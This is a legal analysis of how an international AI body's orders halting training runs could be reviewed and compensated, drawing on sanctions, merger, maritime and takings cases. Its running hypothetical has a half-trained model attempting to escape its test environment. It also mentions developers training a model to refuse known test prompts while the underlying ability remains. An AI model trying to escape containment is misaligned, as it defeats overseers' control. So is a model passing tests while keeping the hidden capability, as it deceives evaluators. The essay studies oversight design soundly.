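The standard of review is how closely a panel checks a decision. In *de novo* review, the panel considers all the evidence and decides for itself whether the run should stop. Under a reasonableness standard, it asks whether a sensible body could have ordered the halt, even if the panel would not have done so. If it reviews legality only, it checks the body's powers and procedure but does not assess the danger. The law of the sea comes close to this last standard when it forbids judges to review the Seabed Authority's discretion.

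In a hypothetical case, the body's evaluators test a half-trained model 200 times and record attempts to break out of the test environment in six trials. The body halts the run. Independent experts then run 300 trials and record one attempt.

| Standard | What the panel asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | On everything known today, should this run stop? | Depends on why the two sets of trials differ |
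| Reasonableness | Could a sensible body have ordered the halt after six attempts in 200? | The order stands, unless the evaluators made a serious mistake |
| Legality only | Did the body have power over this run, and did it follow its own procedure? | The order stands if the paperwork is correct |

The two sets of trials give rates of 3 per cent and 0.33 per cent. If the true rate were the same in both, there would be only about a one in fifty chance of at least six of the seven attempts occurring in the body's trials. The evaluators and the experts therefore probably ran their trials differently. Perhaps the body's prompts hinted at a way out, or the experts gave the model fewer tools. A panel making a fresh decision would have to find out what differed, while a panel reviewing legality would never see the numbers.

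In 2008, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body took a middle course. It told panels to check that the government's risk assessment was supported by coherent reasoning and respectable science, which could include a minority scientific view, but not to carry out their own assessment. This standard would suit AI evaluations quite well, since experts often disagree about them and a body should not have to wait for consensus.

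If the panel judges reasonableness only by what the body knew on the day of the order, it could uphold a halt that was reasonable then but pointless three weeks later. The panel should therefore rule separately on whether the order was lawful when the body issued it and whether the run should stay stopped. The first ruling may affect compensation, and the second determines when the developer can restart.

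The standard could also change as evidence comes in. On day 7 of the sample timetable, a single panel member has only the body's file and the developer's objections, and can do little more than check legality and reasonableness. By day 21, the panel has the independent experts' results, which may be better evidence than the body had. The panel should then decide afresh rather than defer to the original test.

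### Kadi and evidence that nobody will show

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent years contesting a decision whose evidence he could not see. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put him on its list of people associated with al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets as the UN required, but neither told him why. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review. The court said it was reviewing only the EU regulation, not the UN decision that the regulation implemented.

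The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his comments and froze his assets again. He sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled for him. It held that EU authorities must show that at least one of the stated reasons is well founded, and that Kadi did not have to prove he had no links to terrorism. If the authorities refused to give the judges the evidence, the judges would rely only on what they had. The allegations were mostly specific enough to answer, but the EU had no evidence to support them.

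The Kadi cases matter most for a host state that enforces a halt order without seeing the evidence behind it. Its courts could annul the enforcement measure because the government cannot justify it, even though the treaty still obliges the government to keep the run stopped. An international body that wants states to obey its orders therefore has a practical reason to share its evidence with them.

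By the time of the second judgment, the UN had removed Kadi from its list after a review by its Ombudsperson, whose recommendations the sanctions committee cannot easily reject. She asks whether there is enough information to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today, so she can consider information the committee did not have when it made the listing. Petitioners can answer the case against them, but she can show them confidential information only as far as the states that supplied it allow. She also cannot compel states to show her anything, although more than a dozen have agreed to share classified material.

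The Ombudsperson's inquiries are too slow to copy directly. She normally has four months to gather information and two more to discuss it with the petitioner and write her report. A six-month halt would cost the illustrative run about $1.3 billion in chip time.

### Security-cleared advocates

British courts handle secret evidence through special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person in the closed part of a case. They can see and challenge the secret material, but once they have seen it, they normally cannot discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in a case about terrorism suspects that each suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. If the government will not disclose that much, it cannot rely on the material.

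The summary matters because the advocate often cannot tell what is wrong with a piece of evidence. A lawyer who reads that a model produced working attack code may not know that the code came from a public website or that older models write it too, but the developer's engineers would know at once.

Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, won a case in Britain in 2013 that resembles Anthropic's complaint about Fable. The Treasury had barred the bank from the British financial market because of Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury insisted that the Supreme Court look at secret evidence, so the judges held a closed hearing, but the evidence made no difference to their decision. They quashed the ban because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks shared, and had not let the bank respond before imposing it. A developer whose model fails a test could also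 argue that it was singled out, if its competitors' models were tested and failed too.

### What would be secret in a halt

In a training halt, the sensitive material could be a dangerous capability, the model's weights or intelligence from a rival state, and each needs different handling.

A test result may itself be dangerous, for example if the model has written a workable recipe for a pathogen. Hiding such a result from the developer would achieve little, because the developer has the model and could probably get the same answer from it. The aim should be to keep the recipe from spreading, so a few of the developer's staff could read it in a secure room, and the panel could publish a ruling that omits it.

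The exact prompts are a harder problem, because a developer that has them all can train the model to refuse those prompts and leave the underlying ability intact. Anthropic's new filter for Fable targeted the particular technique Amazon had reported. The body could disclose some prompts to the developer and give the rest only to the independent experts, who would use them to check whether a fix works more generally.

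The developer has reason to keep the model's weights secret from the panel, because they are worth stealing and some panel members may come from countries with competing laboratories. The experts could instead send their tests to the developer's facility and receive only the model's answers. Before testing, both sides would record a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The experts could then confirm that they were testing the model the body had halted and not a less dangerous version.

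Intelligence from another state is the hardest evidence to handle fairly. Suppose Washington tells the body that a Chinese developer is secretly training its model to attack power grids, but will not reveal the source. The claim might be true, but Washington also gains if the run stops. A security-cleared advocate would help only if Washington agreed to clear someone the developer trusted, and the international body would have no security service of its own to vet advocates.

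A treaty could let such intelligence trigger a halt but not sustain one. The body would have until the panel's first ruling, on day 7 of the sample timetable, to inspect the run and find evidence that it could show the developer at least in summary. If it found none, the halt would lapse. This would sometimes let a dangerous run resume because its developer had hidden the work well. But without this limit, a rival government could stop any run indefinitely with an accusation that nobody could check.

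### Who has to prove what

The body should have to prove its case, because it chose to issue the order and knows its reasons. Otherwise, a developer would have to prove that a model has no dangerous ability, which current tests cannot establish. Under a reform proposal for American law published in War on the Rocks, the government would likewise carry the burden of proof throughout, and no restriction could continue without independent validation.

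If the body halts a run that it has approved and the developer has spent money on, the body should have to explain what has changed. There is a respectable argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer instead. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, and an AI developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does. But that argument works better for the approval a developer needs before it starts a run. The developer should still have to hand over the checkpoint, logs and test results, since it alone has them. If it refuses, the panel could assume that the missing material would have hurt the developer's case.

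A treaty must also set how much proof is enough. For the first week of a halt, a low standard would be sensible, similar to the "adequate evidence" test for American nuclear orders that take effect immediately. By day 21 the panel could require the body to show that its case is more likely right than wrong.

Under that stricter test, the body would need to show only that the chance of disaster is probably high enough, and the harm plausibly large enough, to justify a halt. Even a 1 per cent chance can justify one if the harm is large enough, so the body would not have to prove that a disaster is likely. A panel that demanded such proof would lift almost every halt, including many worth keeping.

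### How far to trust the body

The first argument for deference is that the body employs specialists who follow many training runs, while panel members see one file for a few weeks. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The panel also risks more by wrongly lifting a halt, which may allow irreversible harm, than by wrongly keeping one in force, which wastes money. Finally, somebody has to take responsibility for security. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

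These are good reasons to defer to a body that has used its expertise. They are much weaker when officials write the justification after the decision, as the Pentagon did in part, or wait a month before acting on supposedly urgent information, as happened with the American wind farms. An international body would also have a weaker claim to deference than a national government, because voters can't remove it for misjudging a threat, and some of the states that run it may have companies that profit from the halt.

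The panel can meet both concerns by deferring on how much risk is acceptable and checking the facts closely. If states have agreed in the treaty that a 1 per cent chance of mass casualties is too high, the panel should not rule that 2 per cent is acceptable. But it should check for itself whether the evaluators tested the right checkpoint, counted the attempts correctly and ran the same test on competing models, because these are ordinary questions of fact on which it has no reason to defer to the body.

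In the first few days, no outsider will have had time to rerun anything, so a panel would have to take most of the body's account on trust. It probably should, as long as the body has put its reasons in writing and the developer has had a chance to answer them.

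## When the international body itself would owe compensation

A halted developer seeking compensation from the international body needs a rule that makes the body responsible for the loss and a court that can order it to pay. The existing rules on responsibility are fairly complete, except that they do not cover a halt that was lawful but mistaken. Finding a court is harder, because most international organisations are immune from suit in national courts unless they consent.

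### Whose act a halt is

The fullest statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, and the Commission concedes that they do not necessarily carry the authority of its older articles on states, because it had few cases to work from.

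An organisation is responsible when an act is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. Under Articles 6 and 8 of the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, what officials do in their official capacity counts as the organisation's act even if they exceed their authority. A halt order signed by a Director-General would therefore still be the body's act, even if only the Council had the power to issue it.

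When the host state's police enter a data centre under national law, they act for the host state. Under Article 7, their conduct would count as the body's only if the state had placed them at the body's disposal and the body had "effective control" over what they did. A cloud company that cuts off a customer on its national regulator's orders is not the body's agent either. It might become one if the body itself had given it the job, for instance under a standing contract to shut down clusters on request. If the body uses a remote switch like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, the shutdown is plainly its own act, because no intermediary carries out the order.

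The body may also be responsible for what it makes the host state do. Article 15 covers an organisation that directs and controls a state's wrongful act. Under the commentary in the United Nations yearbook, a binding decision could count as direction and control if it leaves the state no lawful way to comply. But the act must also be one that would be wrongful if the organisation itself committed it. If the halt breaches an investment treaty between the host state and the developer's home state, Article 15 would probably not apply, because the body is not a party to that treaty.

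Article 16, on coercion, has no such condition. According to the commentary, a binding decision would count as coercion only in exceptional circumstances, when the state has no effective choice. The superintelligence drafts might create those circumstances, since a host state that refused to enforce a halt could face sanctions or even military strikes on its data centres.

Article 17 applies when an organisation circumvents one of its own obligations by ordering its members to do what it could not lawfully do itself. The organisation is then responsible from the time of its decision, before police reach the data centre, so that the injured party can seek a remedy early. According to the commentary, however, "circumvents" implies an intention to evade the obligation, which an official who honestly misread a test result would not have.

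Whether the body owes compensation depends largely on how much choice its order leaves the host state. An order to stop a named run by midnight leaves almost none. If the order tells the state to bring the risk under control and the state closes the whole facility, other cloud customers who lose service have a better claim against the state than against the body. Where both are responsible, Article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles on the responsibility of international organizations allows claims against either, but nobody can recover the same loss twice.

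### Breach, necessity and reparation

The developer must also identify an obligation that the body broke. The Commission's articles set out the consequences of a breach but leave the obligations themselves to treaties and other rules. The pause clause in the superintelligence drafts is so loosely worded that there may be very little to breach. The articles also do not cover harm from acts that international law does not prohibit, so a mistaken but lawful halt gives the developer no right to compensation under them.

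Even a body that broke its own treaty has a possible defence. Article 25 lets an organisation plead necessity if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and if protecting that interest is one of its functions. A body created to prevent AI catastrophes would easily meet the last condition. It would have more trouble showing that a full stop was the only way if a cap on further compute would have been enough. It also cannot use the defence if it helped to create the emergency. If the plea succeeds, the body may still owe compensation for any material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

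If the breach has no excuse, the body must end it by lifting the halt and make full reparation. Nothing can restore lost weeks, so most of the reparation would be money, including any lost profits the claimant can establish, and interest where full reparation requires it. The amount falls if the injured party contributed to the loss. The United Nations once reduced a payment over the shooting of a civilian vehicle in the Congo because the driver had been negligent. A developer that sent the evaluators the wrong checkpoint could have its compensation reduced for the same reason.

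The articles cover claims by states and other international organisations, but leave open whether a company has rights of its own. In practice the developer's home government would usually have to present the claim, possibly after the developer had tried every effective remedy available to it. This can work when a government presses hard enough. After its operation in the Congo in the 1960s, the United Nations compensated nationals of Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Switzerland through letters exchanged with their governments, in which it promised not to evade responsibility where its agents had caused "unjustifiable damage to innocent parties". In a 1970 note, the IAEA's Director General also assumed that the agency could owe restitution or compensation for wrongs connected with its nuclear inspections.

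### When member states share the bill

Under Article 62, a member state is responsible for an organisation's wrongful act only if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, its responsibility is presumed to be secondary to the organisation's. Voting for a halt order in accordance with the body's rules would not normally make a state responsible. A state that forced the body to issue the order, or used the body to escape one of its own obligations, could be responsible under other articles.

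Creditors of an international body may not recover all they are owed. The International Tin Council, which tried to support the world tin price, ran out of money in 1985 while owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the member states did not have to pay its debts. The states settled the following year for £182.5 million, far less than the creditors had claimed.

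Article 40 requires organisations to ensure that their members give them the means to pay. The United Nations commentary warns that payment is at risk when the budget has no line for it, but it rejects any duty of members to the injured party if the organisation cannot pay. Most governments that commented agreed. Two of them made suggestions that suit an AI body rather well. Belarus thought a special rule could make members secondarily liable where an organisation's work involved dangerous resources. Iran thought the main burden should fall on the members whose role in the decision had contributed to the harm. In Scher and colleagues' draft, those members would be the United States and China, since each could have vetoed the order.

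The Commission adopted neither suggestion as a general rule, but a treaty could. Under Article 64, the articles give way to special rules, including an organisation's own rules about its dealings with its members. If the treaty did not make the body a legal person separate from its members, most of the articles probably would not apply to it, and the developer's home state would have to claim against the members themselves.

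### Immunity and the need for another remedy

States give international organisations immunity mainly so that no single government can interfere with their work through its courts. If a court in Texas or Shenzhen could award a local developer billions of dollars over a halt, an AI body would hesitate to stop training runs there.

Two British programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, brought the leading European case. According to the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, they worked for a British company that placed them at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt in 1977. After the agency ended the arrangement, they asked the German courts to recognise them as its employees, but the courts upheld the agency's immunity. The human rights court accepted that decision in 1999. One "material factor" was whether the men had reasonable alternative means of protecting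 their rights, and the court found that they did, through the agency's own appeals board and possible claims against the firms that had hired them out.

Some national courts have since used this reasoning to refuse immunity. Belgian courts did so in a dispute between the Western European Union, a defence organisation, and an employee called Siedler, because they did not think the organisation's internal appeals commission was independent. Austria's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in 2022 in a case about an OPEC employee.

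But under *Waite and Kennedy*, an international body can keep its immunity even when claimants have no other remedy. In 2013 the human rights court upheld the UN's immunity against a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995, even though the relatives had no other way to claim against the UN. The court gave great weight to the fact that the peacekeepers had been acting under the Security Council's powers to protect international peace.

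If the treaty provided no tribunal, a developer in France would have a respectable argument that immunity left it with no remedy, and that an appeal to the body's own council would not be independent enough. The body would answer that it protects international security, so the dispute is closer to the Srebrenica case than to an employment dispute in Darmstadt. It might add that the developer could sue the French state, much as the programmers could have sued the firms that hired them out. Developers in the United States, China or the Emirates could not make this argument, because none of those countries is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

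### The Haiti cholera suits

American courts do not ask whether there is another remedy when a treaty gives an organisation full immunity. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal and killed roughly 10,000 people. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from all legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. Section 29 also requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes. The UN set up no claims procedure for the victims, and in 2013 it declined to consider their claims, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

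The victims sued in New York, in a claim that covered 5,000 people, according to Mcfadden (2016) in *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit*. They argued that the UN could not claim immunity under the Convention after ignoring its duty under Section 29 to settle disputes. The trial judge rejected this in January 2015 because only an express waiver could remove the UN's immunity, as Opinio Juris' *SDNY Finds UN Immune in Haiti Cholera Case* (2015) explains. The Second Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that immunity did not depend on fulfilling that duty.

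Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) argues that "legally indefensible" was clearly wrong after the appeal ruling, but still urges the UN to offer the victims some process. The UN apologised in December 2016 and announced a $400 million programme for Haiti, but states contributed only a small part of the money.

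A second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for damage that peacekeepers cause without operational necessity. The courts rejected this argument too. A treaty could therefore entitle developers to compensation for wrongful halts and still leave them unable to enforce that right in New York. A developer would need an express waiver, or a tribunal with jurisdiction over the international body.

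### *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

A 2019 US Supreme Court ruling briefly seemed to offer more. Farmers and fishers in Gujarat had sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, over a $450 million loan for a coal-fired power plant that they said had damaged their health and livelihoods. The Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). American law allows people to sue foreign governments over their commercial activity in the United States.

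The farmers gained nothing from it. The D.C. Circuit (2021) dismissed their case because the central harmful activity had taken place in India, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted, after an earlier ruling in the same case, that not even a trickle of claims would follow.

A developer halted in Texas could at least point to harm in the United States. But ordering a company to stop on safety grounds is regulation, which courts do not treat as commerce. American law also allows some claims against foreign governments for damage to property in the United States, but it excludes claims based on discretionary decisions or on interference with contracts, and these exclusions would rule out most claims over a halt. The statute interpreted in *Jam* also applies only when an organisation has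 no wider protection. If the AI treaty gave the body the same immunity as the UN, the Haiti rulings would be the relevant precedent.

Treaties can provide ways around an international body's immunity from suit. The European Space Agency's founding convention obliges its council to waive immunity where relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. The Seabed Authority accepts the jurisdiction of a specialised chamber. A developer would also want the waiver to cover enforcement, because an organisation that loses a case can still be immune from having its bank accounts seized.

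### The fault rule: three blocked mergers

If the treaty did provide a tribunal, the treaty would still have to say which halts the body pays for. European Union law has the best-tested answer. The EU's courts can order its institutions to pay damages, but the claimant must show a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. If the institution had wide discretion, the breach is serious enough only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on that discretion.

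Three companies sued the European Commission after it prohibited their mergers and the EU courts annulled the prohibitions as unlawful. Their cases are similar to a halted training run because each prohibition stopped a large private project to prevent a predicted harm.

| Company | Merger and year of prohibition | Sum claimed | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | Legrand, 2001 | €1.66 billion | €50,000 |
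| MyTravel (formerly Airtours) | First Choice, 1999 | About £518 million | Nothing |
| UPS | TNT Express, 2013 | €1.74 billion | Nothing |

Schneider had already bought almost all of Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, when the Commission prohibited the merger. The Commission had never clearly told Schneider about one of its objections, so Schneider had no proper chance to answer it or offer a remedy. In 2007 the lower EU court found this serious enough for damages. It ordered the Commission to pay two-thirds of the loss in value caused by the delayed sale of Legrand, plus some legal and other costs. In 2009 the Court of Justice overturned the award for the loss in value. It ruled that Schneider had broken the causal link by choosing to sell Legrand before the Commission finished its second review. Schneider could still recover the extra costs of taking part in that review, which the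 lower court set at €50,000 a year later.

MyTravel lost at an earlier stage. The court had annulled the prohibition after finding a series of errors in the Commission's economic analysis, but in 2008 it ruled that such errors in a complex assessment were not serious enough for damages. The judges worried that a regulator would become too timid to do its work if it faced damages for every annulled decision.

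In the UPS case, the Commission had changed the economic model it used to predict prices and did not show UPS the final version. The General Court accepted in 2022 that this was a sufficiently serious breach. The court still dismissed the claim because UPS had not proved that it would have been allowed to buy TNT if it had seen the model. UPS's appeal failed.

A halted developer could face each of these obstacles. If evaluators misjudged an ambiguous test, the court might regard the error as ordinary. If they concealed the test, the developer would still have to prove that the body would otherwise have let the run continue. A developer that gave up its chip lease after two weeks might have caused the rest of the loss itself, as Schneider had.

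The fault rule sometimes leads to an award when the authority has no evidence. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, won €50,000 for damage to its reputation after the EU put it on a sanctions list and could not substantiate the reasons. The courts rejected the company's much larger claims for lost business.

### Ships stopped on suspicion

The law of the sea can require compensation even when no one was at fault. Under Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there is reasonable ground to suspect, for example, piracy or slave trading. If the suspicions "prove to be unfounded" and the ship has not committed any act justifying them, Article 110(3) entitles it to compensation for any loss, even if the boarding was lawful.

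The other compensation clauses for stopped ships look similar but are narrower.

- Article 106 applies when a state seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy "without adequate grounds". A reasonable mistake would probably not qualify, because the clause looks at the grounds for the seizure and not at what the search found.
- Article 111(8) compensates a ship stopped outside territorial waters in circumstances that "do not justify" hot pursuit, which is the right to chase a suspected offender out to sea. It turns on whether the pursuit met the legal conditions.
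- Article 7 of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, entitles a ship to compensation if inspectors or other officials have "unduly detained or delayed" it. A court has to decide how much delay was reasonable.

Successful claims are rare, and no international court appears to have awarded compensation under Article 110(3). The best-known award for an unlawful pursuit is from 1999, when the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million over the tanker *Saiga*. Guinean patrol boats had chased and fired on the ship without meeting the conditions for hot pursuit. In 2017 an arbitral tribunal awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million after Russia boarded and seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*. Russia rejected the proceedings, and the two countries settled in 2019 for €2.7 million. Both awards depended on unlawful conduct, so neither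 shows how a court would treat an honest mistake.

National courts have read the pollution rule narrowly. The US Coast Guard held the cargo ship *Antonis G. Pappadakis* in Virginia for several months in 2013 on suspicion of dumping oily waste. A jury acquitted the owner, which then sued under the American version of the MARPOL rule. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in 2018 because the Coast Guard had not acted unreasonably.

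Claims under Article 110(3) may be lacking partly because a boarding often lasts only hours, so the loss is small. The ship's own government may also have agreed to the search or prefer not to sue an ally, and navies can settle minor damage quietly. None of this suggests that the rule would stay unused for training runs, where a halt can cost over $100 million and the developer has a strong reason to claim.

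### The three kinds of halt under each rule

The table shows how the EU's fault rule and the rule in Article 110(3) would apply to halts of AI training, though no draft treaty contains either rule. It has separate rows for unlawful halts where the danger was real and where it was not.

| Type of halt | Fault rule | Unfounded-stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistaken | Nothing | Compensation, unless the developer's conduct justified the suspicion |
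| Unlawful, and the danger was real | Compensation if the breach was serious and caused the loss, which is hard to prove | Nothing |
| Unlawful, and the danger was not real | Compensation if the breach was serious and caused the loss | Compensation, with the same exception |

The rules differ most over mistaken halts. Suppose the body stops the illustrative run for 21 days after a careful test, and independent experts then find that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The idle chips have cost $151.2 million. The developer would bear all of that loss under the fault rule, while the body would bear it under the unfounded-stop rule. Among the American reactors that closed in 1979, Maine Yankee could have claimed its replacement power costs of about $32 million under the unfounded-stop rule because its pipes turned out to be sound, but Beaver Valley could not have claimed because it needed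 repairs.

The rules also give different results when the wrong official halts a run that is dangerous. Under the unfounded-stop rule, the body owes nothing because the suspicion was correct. Under the fault rule, it could owe compensation, but it would argue that the right official would have stopped the run anyway. If a valid order would have followed five days later, the breach caused at most five days of loss, or $36 million in chip time.

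The exception for a ship's own conduct would matter a good deal in AI. In an American case of 1826, the Portuguese ship *Marianna Flora* had fired on a US Navy schooner it mistook for a pirate, and the navy seized the ship as a pirate. The Supreme Court refused the owners damages, although the ship was innocent, because its own conduct had created the suspicion. A developer that hid its logs or failed to declare the run might lose compensation for the same reason, even if its model was harmless. If the body stopped a whole class of runs because of one company's test result, the other developers would have the strongest claims, because they would have done nothing to justify the suspicion.

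It is harder to say when a suspicion about a model has proved unfounded. Evaluators cannot clear a half-trained model the way sailors can clear a ship by searching it for slaves or weapons, so a developer that had to prove its model safe would almost never be paid. The treaty could instead tie compensation to the reason given in the order. Suppose the treaty set a limit of 1 per cent on escape attempts, and the body stopped a run because the model tried to escape in 3 per cent of trials. The suspicion would count as unfounded once the experts showed that the true rate was below 1 per cent. This would not work under the drafts' pause clause, which does not require the body to give a reason.

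A treaty can combine the two rules. A 2005 protocol on unlawful acts at sea lets states board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, usually with the consent of the state where the ship is registered. The boarding state is liable if the grounds for boarding prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, or if the measures were unlawful or went further than reasonably required. The same clause in an AI treaty would make the international body liable for mistaken halts, and for halts of dangerous runs that lasted longer than the danger required.

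## Claims by a developer against its own government

Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so an American developer that trains its models in Texas cannot use one to sue the United States. The leading American and Chinese developers do much of their training at home. If the international body is immune from suit, such a developer would have to bring its claim against its own government, whose officials enforced the halt. The claim would depend on domestic property and state liability law.

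### When a regulation becomes a taking

In the United States, the claim would rest on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot lift a halt. The court usually assumes that the order was lawful, because a company that disputes this is supposed to challenge the order elsewhere. Takings law could therefore cover lawful but mistaken halts, which the EU's fault rule leaves out. An unlawful order does not always rule out a takings claim, though. In 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions that the Supreme Court had considered almost certainly unlawful.

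The government nearly always has to pay when it seizes or occupies property. Regulation is harder to classify. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a test with two stages. A rule that eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of a property is a taking in itself. For anything less, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case in which the Supreme Court let New York City forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

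- how much the owner loses;
- whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
- the character of the government's action, which roughly means whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary regulation.

Two later cases concern temporary restrictions. In *First English* (1987), Los Angeles County had banned building in a canyon after a flood destroyed a church's camp there. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if the government later withdraws it. The Court did not decide whether this ban was a taking, and a California court later found that it was not.

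In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had stopped almost all house building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The owners argued that losing all use of their land for that time was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that judges must apply the *Penn Central* factors and consider the property's whole life, including the years after a ban ends. But it suggested that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

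Compensation is easier to claim for temporary physical damage. In Arkansas Game & Fish Commission v. United States (2012), the commission sought payment because federal engineers had flooded its forest in six consecutive growing seasons, destroying or degrading more than 18 million board feet of timber. The Supreme Court ruled that temporary flooding can be a taking, and the commission eventually kept its $5.7 million award. A halt order does not physically intrude on the developer's premises, so a court would probably treat it more like the Tahoe moratorium.

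### The gold mines

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials during the Second World War, closed most American gold mines with Limitation Order L-208. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop all work except maintenance. Violators faced fines and imprisonment, according to the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). The order exempted small mines, and other owners could appeal to the Board by letter on grounds of "exceptional and unreasonable hardship". The order lasted nearly 33 months, until 30 June 1945.

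The stated reason for the order was a shortage of materials, but the mines were already unable to buy new equipment. The Board mainly hoped that gold miners would move to copper mines, which were short of skilled workers, though few did.

Six mine owners won in the Court of Claims in 1956, after Congress had waived the time limit for suing. The government estimated that it might have to pay between $30 million and $60 million if the owners won. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling, and the owners got nothing. The majority reasoned that the government had never taken possession of the mines or made anyone sell equipment, and that the losses were incidental to a reasonable, temporary wartime restriction. It also compared those losses with the much greater sacrifices people have to make in war without payment.

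Justice Harlan dissented, writing that no other wartime order had required a lawful and productive industry to shut down at severe cost. The owners had lost all beneficial use of their mines, and the government had got everything it wanted, which was to close the mines and have the miners discharged. He thought it absurd that compensation should depend on whether officials had planted an American flag on the premises. Officials had done roughly that at a coal mine the government seized in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the owner of that mine received compensation.

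A government defending a halt would have a better justification than the War Production Board, which closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other uses, not because the mines were dangerous. But the majority relied heavily on the war, and a court might be less willing to accept such losses in peacetime. The gold was also still in the ground in 1945, whereas a developer's lead over its rivals may not survive a halt of 33 months.

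Harlan's argument would be stronger if the government put the halted chips to its own use, because the law is fairly clear when the state acquires something. In June 2026 the law professor Ilya Somin argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies would violate the Takings Clause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agreed that forcing the companies to hand over half their stock would probably be unconstitutional. A halt that leaves the chips and the model with their owners is much harder to call a taking.

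### The reprocessing plant at Barnwell

Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. The company received a construction permit in December 1970 and began work in 1971, but it needed a second licence to operate the plant. When new environmental rules put the project in doubt, regulators let the company continue "at their own risk", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988).

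Concern about what other countries might do with the same technology eventually stopped the Barnwell plant. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from reprocessed fuel. In April 1977, with the plant nearly complete, President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its related licensing proceedings that December. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld the commission's decision as a moratorium expected to last about two years, but warned that the agency could not refuse to decide applications indefinitely.

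President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. The agency did not reopen the licensing proceedings, and the company did not ask it to. Allied-General instead sued for $500 million. Judge Yannello of the Claims Court dismissed the suit in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* in 1987. He accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that the government had encouraged companies to enter the industry and had then given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with other countries. But he held that the claim was premature because the agency had never refused the licence. He added that it would fail anyway, since the company had built its plant under a law that already allowed refusals on security grounds. He compared the company to food companies that invest in a sweetener later found to cause cancer.

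The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for takings claims against the United States, also ruled against the company in February 1988. It gave two independent reasons. Nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and the company knew when it built the plant that it might not get the licence. The judges thought "the novelty of nuclear fission" made it impossible to suppose the government had promised to ignore unforeseen dangers. Official encouragement did not help the company because it was neither a contract nor a guarantee.

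Allied-General's business partner NL Industries, which was to transport used fuel to Barnwell, also lost in a companion case, *NL Industries, Inc. v. The United States* (Federal Circuit, 1988). Cloud companies whose chips were left idle by a halt could expect a similar ruling.

The court's first reason has been weaker since *Lucas* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid paying for a total loss of land value merely by declaring the use harmful. The second remains a serious obstacle for AI developers. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atlas Corp. v. United States* (1990) summarises a ruling that uranium producers had to pay to make their waste safe, although nobody had recognised the long-term danger when the government first hired them.

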